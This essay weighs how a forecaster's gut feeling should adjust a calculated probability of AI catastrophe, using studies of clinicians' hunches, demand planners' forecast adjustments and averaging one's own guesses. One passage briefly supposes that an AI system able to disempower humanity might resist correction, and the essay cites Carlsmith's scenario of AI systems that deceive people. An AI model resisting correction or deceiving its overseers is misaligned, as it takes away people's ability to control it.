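Family doctors see many feverish children and very few dangerous infections, so they often have to judge a child before any clear symptom appears. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, asked doctors in Flanders to record, for each of 3,890 children, both whether the illness looked serious from the history and examination and whether they had a feeling that something was wrong, even if they couldn't say why.

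The doctors judged 3,369 children not to be seriously ill, but six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt that something was wrong with 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six, despite the reassuring examination. Acting on the feeling could therefore have caught a third of the missed cases, but would also have raised 44 false alarms. The feeling was 25.5 times as common among the missed cases as among the other children, a far larger ratio than the one for the surprise question. But it is based on only two children, and the data are compatible with any ratio from about 8 to 82.

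A larger English study was much less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) followed 8,394 children with coughs and chest infections. Clinicians reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases, and those children had about two and a half times the odds of being admitted to hospital in the next 30 days. When the researchers accounted for signs such as wheezing and laboured breathing, the odds ratio fell to 1.11, which is indistinguishable from no effect, so the feeling had mostly reflected what the clinicians could see and hear.

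The difference in definitions explains part of the disagreement. The English clinicians reported a gut feeling far more often, and many probably meant only that the child was ill. Turnbull and colleagues came closer to the Flemish definition when they counted only the 242 children with a bad feeling and a low severity score, but they still found no reliable link with admission. With so few admissions, they couldn't exclude even a fourfold increase in the odds. Antibiotics might also have prevented some admissions that the hunches correctly predicted, since 82% of the children who prompted a bad feeling received them, against 26% of the others. The researchers doubt this, because other studies found that antibiotics did little to prevent admissions for these infections.

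Even after adjustment for the child's symptoms, the odds of an antibiotic prescription were nearly six times as high when the clinician had a gut feeling, although the feeling added almost nothing to predictions of which children would get worse. The clinicians let it influence their prescribing much more than its record justified.

Reassurance can be informative too. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) studied 162 feverish children in an emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. A bad feeling was 3.1 times as common for the infected children as for the others. Doctors felt reassured about 44 of the 116 children without such an infection and only two of the 46 with one, so reassurance was nearly nine times as common in the first group. This is one small study at one hospital. It gives some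 support to people who treat their own lack of alarm as evidence, but these doctors had seen many feverish children recover and knew what that looked like.

Experience did not reliably improve the hunches. Gupta and colleagues report that the surprise question did better when experienced clinicians answered it and when it covered shorter periods. Van Lummel and colleagues found that neither made a notable difference, and in the Dutch cancer study specialists did no better than trainee doctors or nurses. More experienced doctors in Flanders had fewer hunches, perhaps because they had learned to recognise the warning signs consciously, but their hunches were about as accurate as those of other doctors. In England, more experienced clinicians had more hunches, but these were no more accurate either. Two decades of thinking about AI is therefore a weak reason to trust a researcher's gut reaction.

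### Overruling the forecast

Unlike these clinicians, demand planners decide every month whether to change a calculated number. Their companies forecast each product's sales with software, and the planners alter the forecasts they disagree with, sometimes for a stated reason and sometimes because a figure looks wrong.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Increases were much less likely than reductions to help, and more often went in the wrong direction.

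*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives more detail on the same companies, a retailer and manufacturers of food, medicines and cleaning products. At the manufacturers, the changes to forecasts reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If the companies had allowed only reductions, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to optimism about promotions and price cuts, encouraged by colleagues in sales.

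They think large changes did better because planners tend to make them only when they have good information, such as advance notice of a large order. A planner who doubles a forecast and turns out to be wrong has to answer to senior managers. Many small changes seemed to serve mainly to show that somebody had looked at the forecast.

This reasoning shouldn't reassure anyone who makes a large change to an estimate of AI risk. Liam Robins cut his model's 37.5% to 3.38%, but no manager would ever confront him with the result. Without that threat, the size of a change is little evidence that the reasons for it are good. The lesson about optimism applies better to AI risk. Planners erred most when they moved a number in the direction they and their colleagues hoped for, which for AI catastrophe is usually down. A forecaster who has publicly warned of disaster may be tempted to raise the estimate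 instead.

When the retailer's planners increased forecasts, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. They were often working out how much stock to hold so that the shops would rarely run out, and calling the result a forecast. A person who raises an estimate of AI risk to be safe makes the same mistake, because other people will read the figure as a probability.

Planners could also explain almost any movement in a sales graph, including random ones. Fildes and Goodwin compare this to financial news on the day in December 2003 when American forces captured Saddam Hussein. US government bond prices rose and then, half an hour later, fell, and a news channel gave his capture as the reason both times. Explanations like these, which would fit either a rise or a fall, are no reason to change a forecast.

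Later evidence is less favourable to the planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues. A statistical correction for the planners' usual biases did improve the adjusted forecasts, but it requires a record of past errors.

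### What the useful hunches had in common

Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for intuitive expertise* sets two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be predictable, and the person must have had a chance to learn its regularities. Both conditions can be met even where luck plays a large part. In poker and warfare, better moves succeed more often, so players and commanders can learn which moves are better. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* adds that the feedback people learn from must be immediate and accurate.

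The medical results broadly fit this pattern. Family doctors often see the same kinds of illness, and a child's breathing and colour are dependable cues. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that poor feedback may explain why experience didn't make their clinicians more accurate. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics to a child who then recovers doesn't find out whether the child would have recovered without them, and may remember the hunch as correct.

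The companies' experience shows that feedback alone is not enough. Their planners received sales figures every month for hundreds of products, yet kept raising forecasts that they should have lowered. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which people kept making harmful changes even though a display showed them that the changes were costing money. It probably didn't help that none of the four companies kept a proper record of why the planners made each change. The planners could see that a forecast had been wrong, but not which kind of reason tended to mislead them.

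To improve an estimate, a hunch also has to contain information the calculation lacks. In Flanders, the strongest influence on the doctors' feelings, apart from a history of convulsions, was a parent's belief that this illness was unlike any the child had had before, which a standard examination can easily leave out. The English hunches lost their value once the researchers had accounted for wheeze and laboured breathing. The 2006 paper reviews experiments in which people improved statistical forecasts when they had reliable news of a coming event, such as a sales promotion, that the forecast didn't reflect. People without such news often changed the forecast anyway, because they saw patterns in random variation.

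Doctors can use a hunch in a formal calculation. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a checklist for ruling out serious infection in children that includes the clinician's gut feeling alongside breathlessness, high temperature and, in toddlers, diarrhoea. It identifies 97% of serious infections and correctly rules them out in 87% of the other children. Researchers could justify including the gut feeling because they could compare it with what later happened to the children.

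### The same conditions applied to AI catastrophe

There are no past AI catastrophes to learn from, but a defender of gut reactions can reply that doctors' hunches don't depend on having seen many disasters either. Only 21 of the 3,890 Flemish children had a serious infection, so the doctors can't have seen many. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research suggesting that a doctor's gut feeling depends above all on knowing what is normal, and is a reaction to departures from it. Similarly, an engineer who works with AI systems every day might notice that a new one is behaving strangely without being able to say what is wrong.

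This is a good argument for taking such an engineer's worry about a particular system seriously, but a weaker defence of a feeling about the whole century. Feverish children look much the same from one decade to the next, whereas what counts as normal for AI systems changes with every generation of models. The Flemish researchers could also use hospital records to show that departures from normal sometimes meant serious infection. Nobody can yet show which kinds of strange behaviour in an AI system lead to a loss of control.

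Another reply is that people do get feedback on parts of the estimate, because they make dated predictions about AI progress and soon learn whether they were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament now have known answers, some of them about AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on those 38, which cover events up to mid-2025. The two groups' median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 had differed about eightfold, and their equal record on the short-range questions gives no reason to prefer either group's long-range figure.

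People already get some feedback on the first three of Carlsmith's six premises, which cover whether dangerous systems are feasible, wanted and hard to make safe. They get much less on the last three, which cover what happens once such systems are in use.

| | First three premises | Last three premises | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith in 2021 | 21% | 25% | 5.1% |
| Superforecasters in 2023 | 42% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

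The superforecasters were twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith about the premises that evidence from present-day AI bears on, and about fifty times as optimistic about the rest. Multiplying medians can't fully explain a gap that wide. A forecaster with well-trained instincts about the pace of AI progress could still have untrained ones about the question that divides the two sides.

Smaller accidents could give people some practice in judging the later premises. Each time an AI system misbehaves in use, people can see how quickly the developer notices, whether the fix works and how governments respond. Someone who has predicted dozens of such episodes may have a useful sense of how well institutions correct themselves. That experience is a weaker guide to an unrecoverable accident, because a system capable of disempowering humanity might resist correction in ways that earlier systems couldn't.

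The condition that a hunch should contain something the calculation lacks is much easier to meet, since six premises can't hold everything a person knows. But the planners also had knowledge that their software lacked, and mostly didn't use it well. If people know something the calculation leaves out, that is a reason to identify it and write it down, but it doesn't show that their gut reaction reflects it.

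The evidence against hunches also applies less well to AI risk than it might seem to. The cancer model that outperformed the oncologists was trained on data from tens of thousands of patients whose outcomes were known. Carlsmith's calculation isn't based on any known outcomes, so its main advantage over a gut reaction is that other people can inspect its parts.

A forecaster can still check how often events that would surprise them happen, as the emergency department study did for its clinicians. They can write down fifty dated predictions about AI for the coming year, on such things as test scores, product launches, accidents and new laws, and rate from one to ten how surprised they would be if each came true. At the end of the year they count how many came true at each rating. If about 15% of the events they rated eight happened, an eight means roughly 15% for them, and they can stop reading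 it as "practically impossible". Fifty predictions are too few to separate 1% from 0.1%, though, and the end of ordinary life will probably feel more shocking than an equally unlikely test score.

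## Deciding how far the number should move

A forecaster whose gut reaction disagrees with a calculated 5% needs a rule for choosing the new number, or it will depend on their mood. If the reaction isn't a number, such as "I wouldn't be surprised," they can treat it as evidence and multiply the calculated odds by a likelihood ratio. If it is a probability, such as 20%, they can take a weighted average of it and the calculated figure. Using both methods on the same reaction would count it twice.

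### Treating the reaction as evidence

A reaction is evidence that a catastrophe is coming only if people are more likely to have it when one is coming than when one isn't. Someone who would feel equally uneasy either way learns nothing from their unease, however strong it is. A response can also be informative when its face value is wrong. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) describes an imaginary weather forecaster who says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. Both figures are badly calibrated, but a listener who knows the forecaster's habit can be certain of rain when the forecast is 60%.

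Nobody has a track record for gut reactions to AI catastrophe, but the "surprise question", which asks clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a given period, can serve as a stand-in. In pooled studies, clinicians answered "I wouldn't be surprised" about 2.2 times as often for patients who died as for those who lived. A forecaster whose estimate is 5% has odds of 1 to 19. If a catastrophe wouldn't surprise them, the odds become about 2.2 to 19, and the estimate rises to about 10%. If it would surprise them, the same studies imply multiplying the odds by 0.45, which lowers the estimate to about 2.3%.

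| Estimate before the check | After "I wouldn't be surprised" | After "I would be surprised" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.22% | 0.045% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 60% | 23% |
| 80% | 90% | 64% |

The estimate should fall when the scene feels shocking, just as it should rise when the scene feels plausible. Someone at 5% should expect to answer "I would be surprised" about two times in three, and the two possible updated estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, average to 5%. Someone who raises the estimate after a plausible scene but doesn't lower it after a shocking one will drift upwards without learning anything.

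Even 2.2 is high for this purpose, because it measures the hunch on its own, and a forecaster checking a calculation needs to know how much the hunch adds to the calculation. After the researchers adjusted for visible symptoms, the English clinicians' hunches about coughing children had an odds ratio of only 1.11, which would raise a 5% estimate to no more than 5.5%.

People who run several checks can count one feeling several times. A forecaster might find a catastrophe unsurprising, write a disaster history with little effort, and then judge the event about as likely as two heads in a row. If these reactions were independent and each multiplied the odds by about 2.2, together they would raise 5% to 37%. If a single sense of dread produced all three, the forecaster should count it only once, which gives 10.5%.

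Unease about the number itself needs a different calculation, because it is evidence about whether the forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose they think there is a 75% chance that working through everything they know would bring them to 2%, and a 25% chance that it would bring them to 14%. These average to their current estimate of 5%. They then feel that 5% is too low. If they are twice as likely to feel this when 14% is the right answer as when 2% is, the chance that 14% is right rises from 25% to 40%, and the estimate becomes 0.4 × 14% + 0.6 × 2% = 6.8%. If they are equally likely to feel it in both cases, the estimate stays at 5%. Applying the ratio of two directly to the odds of catastrophe would have given 9.5%, which is too high because even an infallible feeling could raise the estimate only to 14%.

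### Averaging the two numbers

When the gut answer is a number, the forecaster can average it with the calculated one on the log-odds scale. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 5% becomes −2.94, 20% becomes −1.39 and 50% becomes 0. Lindley and colleagues prefer this scale because people's errors are probably about the same size everywhere on it. On the percentage scale, errors tend to be smaller near 0% and 100% than near 50%.

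The average depends on three quantities. The typical error of the calculated estimate is *m*, and that of the gut answer is *g*, both in log-odds. An error here is the distance between a stated number and the one the forecaster would reach by reasoning perfectly from everything they know. The correlation between the two errors is *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The gut answer should get the weight

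*w* = (*m*² − *r* × *m* × *g*) ÷ (*m*² + *g*² − 2 × *r* × *m* × *g*)

and the calculated estimate should get the rest, 1 − *w*. The error of the average is (1 − *w*) times the model's error plus *w* times the gut's error, and this value of *w* makes its variance as small as possible.

Suppose the model's estimate is 5%, with a typical error of 1 in log-odds, and the gut estimate is 20%, with a typical error of 1.5. An error of 1 in either direction moves 5% to 1.9% or 12.5%, and an error of 1.5 moves 20% to about 5% or 53%. If the errors are unrelated, the gut estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5²), or 0.31. The weighted average of the log-odds is 0.69 × (−2.94) + 0.31 × (−1.39) = −2.46, which is 7.8%.

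| Correlation between errors (*r*) | Weight of the gut answer | Combined estimate | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 7.8% | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 7.0% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 6.2% | 0.98 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 5.0% | 1.00 |

The weight reaches zero when *r* equals *m* ÷ *g*, because the gut answer then contains all of the model's error plus some noise of its own, and including it can't help. When *r* is higher, the weight is negative. At *r* = 0.8, a gut answer of 20% would lower the estimate from 5% to 3.5%. This is logically sound, since a high gut answer would then suggest that both numbers were too high. But nobody knows *r* well enough to rely on a negative weight, so treating it as zero is safer.

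The two error sizes matter as much as the correlation. If the gut and the model are equally reliable, each gets half the weight whatever the correlation, and the result is 10.3%. If the forecaster swaps the two errors, so that the gut is more reliable, and assumes no correlation, the result is 13.4%. The forecaster should therefore choose *m*, *g* and *r* before comparing the numbers, because otherwise they could pick the values that produce the answer they like.

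To estimate the size of the errors, Lindley and colleagues asked people to give a range around each probability and assumed that a wider range meant a larger typical error. An estimate's day-to-day drift also suggests a minimum for its typical error. Carlsmith's central estimate in 2021 moved between 1% and 10%, or 2.4 in log-odds, so a typical error of 1 for a calculation like his is not pessimistic. The correlation between the errors is harder to judge. Lindley and colleagues suggest asking how much narrower the range for one probability would become if the other were fixed, but they concede that this may demand too much of people.

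Anything that influences both numbers raises *r*. A forecaster may have read the same scenarios before choosing the premises and consulting their gut, spend their days with friends who all worry about AI, or have seen the product before giving the gut answer. Some people, like Carlsmith, have already lowered their premise probabilities because the whole story felt too specific. The correlation is likely to be smaller if the forecaster wrote down the gut answer first or took the premise probabilities from people with other views.

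Evidence on repeated judgements suggests that zero is too low a guess for the correlation between the two errors. Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues report in *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy* that, in data from three studies, the typical correlation between a person's first and second statements of confidence in the same answers ranged from 0.5 to 0.85. These are correlations between judgements, not errors, and the participants answered the same question twice. But if the errors of a forecaster's gut and model were correlated anywhere in that range, the gut answer in the example would deserve a weight of at most 14%.

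Averaging log-odds works for two imprecise readings of the same belief, but not for two answers when exactly one is right. Nuño Sempere's adjustment for the chance that a model is wrong is an example of the second case, and it uses an ordinary weighted average of 80% and 5% to get 35%. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights would give 23%, which breaks the rules of probability.

### Whether the check tests intuition against itself

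The two estimates being weighted might both be guesses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no class of similar past events and no tested theory supports any estimate of extinction from AI. In their view, forecasters turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which officials then turn back into vague fears. They add that a model can't be used to estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so forecasters have to guess that too. If this is right, the 40% and 65% in Carlsmith's argument are intuitions, and comparing their product with a gut answer only checks intuition against more intuition.

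People who build formal models of AI risk accept part of this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists getting well-calibrated probabilities from experts as one difficulty with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities.

But people can learn from comparing their own judgements if the errors in those judgements differ. Lindley and colleagues compare the problem to surveying. A surveyor who measures the three angles of a triangle with one instrument can still discover a mistake, because the angles must add up to 180 degrees. One of the researchers' subjects estimated his probability of dying from each of five kinds of cause, such as cancer, heart disease and accidents. The probabilities added up to 83%, so he could see that something was wrong without consulting medical statistics.

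Another of their examples is like checking a product of premises against a direct guess. A person puts the chance of dying from cancer at 35%. He also puts the chance of ever developing cancer at 40%, and the chance of dying from it if he does at 70%, which multiply to 28%. If the errors in all three judgements are unrelated and the same size, the best compromise is 31%, with about two and a half times the precision of the direct guess (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). The researchers calculated this on the percentage scale and thought log-odds might suit small probabilities better.

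They also found that correlated errors usually affect the precision of a compromise much more than its value. In an example about an American energy crisis, a person's direct estimate was 70%, while a calculation from conditional probabilities gave 65%. The compromise was 67% whether the errors were unrelated or had a correlation of 0.5. But it was three times as precise as the direct estimate when the errors were unrelated, and only one and a half times as precise when they were correlated. The weights given to the two estimates could hardly change the compromise, because it had to fall between 65% and 70%. They could matter much more to a forecaster choosing between 5% and 20%.

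Comparing one's own judgements can't reveal an error they all share. A surveyor with a stretched measuring tape will record distances that are consistent with each other but all wrong. Similarly, someone who has spent ten years among people who expect catastrophe may set every premise too high and feel comfortable with the product, and someone whose colleagues all laugh at the idea may be just as comfortable with premises set too low. In these cases *r* in the formula is close to 1, and the forecaster learns very little when gut and model agree.

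Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies more strongly to *m* and *g* themselves, because nobody can measure them for small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows but never gives a figure below 1%. Telling the two forecasters apart reliably would take about a hundred million scored questions under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule. Gut estimates that never fall below 1% could therefore have an enormous error on remote risks without any track record showing it.

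Lindley and colleagues faced a version of this problem, since the judgements a person uses to reconcile their probabilities could also be inconsistent. Reconciling those would take further judgements, and so on without end. They saw no way out except to assume that a person is consistent at some stage, and thought it reasonable that someone in a reflective mood, perhaps with pencil and paper, could find and repair their own inconsistencies. They defended using an explicit method, rather than just settling on whatever number seems best, because it directs attention to the information a decision needs. An explicit method also lets people apply the same settings to many questions, so a forecaster who has used *g* = 1.5 for predictions about product launches and laws has less freedom to choose a convenient value for catastrophe.

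This defence shows only that a combined 7% can be a consistent summary of one person's beliefs. It can't make the figure a sound basis for law, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern. They don't object to forecasting existential risk as an academic activity.

### Why the answer changes from day to day

Anyone who repeats the check will get different answers. Paul Christiano has said that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything, and that readers should treat his figures as having half a significant figure. Carlsmith describes days when he can't see how AI could go well. On other days, the story of AI systems that patiently deceive people and then rise up together seems too specific to him to believe.

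Katja Grace suggested that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that the part changes from day to day. To see how large the swings could be, suppose a forecaster starts from odds of 1 to 19 and knows eight considerations, four that double the odds of catastrophe and four that halve them. Together they cancel out, so the probability stays at 5%. But on any given day, only four of the eight come to mind, at random.

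| Considerations in mind that day | Share of days | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two for danger, two for safety | 51% | 5% |
| Three for danger, one for safety | 23% | 17% |
| One for danger, three for safety | 23% | 1.3% |
| All four on the same side | 3% | 46% or 0.3% |

These swings are as wide as the ones Carlsmith reported in 2021, although the forecaster learns nothing new. If Grace is right, a frightening day provides no new information, and nobody should revise a published estimate because of one.

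Carlsmith wonders how the rule about future credences applies to someone like this. The rule allows large swings as long as they average out, and he suggests that it might apply only to a person's average over time. Even under this weaker version, someone who says 1% today but expects to be above 50% on many future days can't defend 1% as their average.

The forecaster in the example would do better to write down all eight considerations than to rely on the moods to balance out. Averaging the daily answers in log-odds gives 5% only because the considerations cancel out. If five of them pointed to danger and three to safety, the full list would give 17%, but the daily answers would average only 9.5%, because each reflects half of what the forecaster knows.

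### Averaging one's own guesses

When people can't list what influences them, averaging several of their guesses is a useful substitute. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was larger for people who gave their second guess three weeks later, presumably because they remembered less of the first.

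Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig reported in 2009 that how much people gain from averaging two of their own guesses depends on how they are told to make the second. According to Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think*, people who simply guessed again gained little. Others were told to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, work out what those reasons implied, and then guess again. Their averages were significantly more accurate than their first guesses, and the improvement was about half of what averaging with another person would have achieved. In their 2014 review, *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, Herzog and Hertwig say that averaging one's own estimates helps to some extent if the estimates aren't redundant.

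The gain from averaging one person's guesses is limited because their errors are correlated. If each guess has a typical error of *e*, and the errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of two guesses has a typical error of *e* × √((1 + *r*) ÷ 2). With *r* = 0.5 that is 13% smaller than *e*, and with *r* = 0.85 it is 4% smaller. Each further guess helps less, and the typical error never falls below *e* × √*r*. With *r* = 0.5 this floor is 71% of *e*, the same as the typical error from averaging two people's independent guesses. Similarly, in three guessing contests at Dutch casinos between 2013 and 2015, averaging a large number of guesses from one person was barely better than averaging two guesses from different people.

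Most of these questions asked for quantities, but Litvinova and colleagues studied confidence, which is closer to a probability of catastrophe. Their participants chose between two answers and stated their confidence, then did the same again later. Averaging the two confidence levels was reliably better than keeping the higher one in all three sets of data. In their simulations, keeping the higher one did better only when people got at least 60% of the questions right, and people usually can't tell whether they face a question that misleads the majority. A forecaster whose gut estimate was 5% one day and 20% another therefore shouldn't adopt 20% just because that feeling was stronger.

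A forecaster can get more from repeated guesses about AI catastrophe by leaving several weeks between them and starting each one by assuming that the last was wrong. Marginal Revolution's *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd* (2020) describes another strategy, making the second estimate from the point of view of someone you often disagree with. This aims to reduce errors that the guesses share, since an AI safety researcher answering as a sceptical economist has to draw on considerations that rarely come to mind otherwise.

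Averaging two gut answers also justifies giving them slightly more weight against the calculation. If two guesses average 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, *g* falls from 1.5 to 1.3. If those errors are unrelated to the model's, the combined estimate becomes 8.6% instead of 7.8%, so a second session of imagining disaster adds little. Carlsmith warns that vividly imagining such things isn't always productive, and that staying motivated and free of depression takes separate care, so two or three sessions are probably enough.

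### Reporting both numbers

A forecaster who has combined the figures should publish the calculated and overall estimates separately, and explain the gap. Readers who see only "7%" can't tell whether to argue with the premises or with the adjustment. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that forecasters should explain their process and the evidence they considered.

Because Liam Robins published both numbers in 2025, readers could see that his reasons didn't justify a seventeenfold cut in the odds. He published both again in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), and explained why he gave superforecasters 60% of the weight in the overall figure. He deferred to them because they have the best record of predicting events, but their record on AI progress is poor, so he deferred only partly. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad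 in July 2025, and it did. Robins called the 60% largely arbitrary. A reader who prefers a 30% weight can recalculate the overall figure as 29.8%.

Separate figures also prevent double counting. A simple average of Robins's 17.42% and the superforecasters' own estimate would give the superforecasters 80% of the weight, because they already have 60% of the weight in his number. Someone combining several people's views can instead use his calculated 42.2% and decide separately how much to trust the superforecasters.

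The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when advanced AI will arrive, published the results of two models for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, along with an overall forecast that its members had adjusted by judgement for factors such as geopolitics. In January 2026 it published an account of how its forecasts had changed, to correct misunderstandings, and it plans to publish updates every quarter. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for one milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. These forecasts concern dates, which events will eventually settle, but anyone estimating the chance of catastrophe could also publish their model results, their adjusted forecast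 and the reasons for any later changes.

The forecaster whose model gives 5% and whose gut estimate is 20% might publish a calculated estimate of 5% by 2070, based on six stated premises, and an overall estimate of 7%. They would explain that they gave 23% of the weight to a direct guess of 20%, written down before multiplying, and that this weight was low because they had read the same scenarios before choosing both numbers. If they later work out what made 20% feel right, they should add it to the premises, recalculate, and give the gut estimate less weight, because the calculation will already include the reason behind it.
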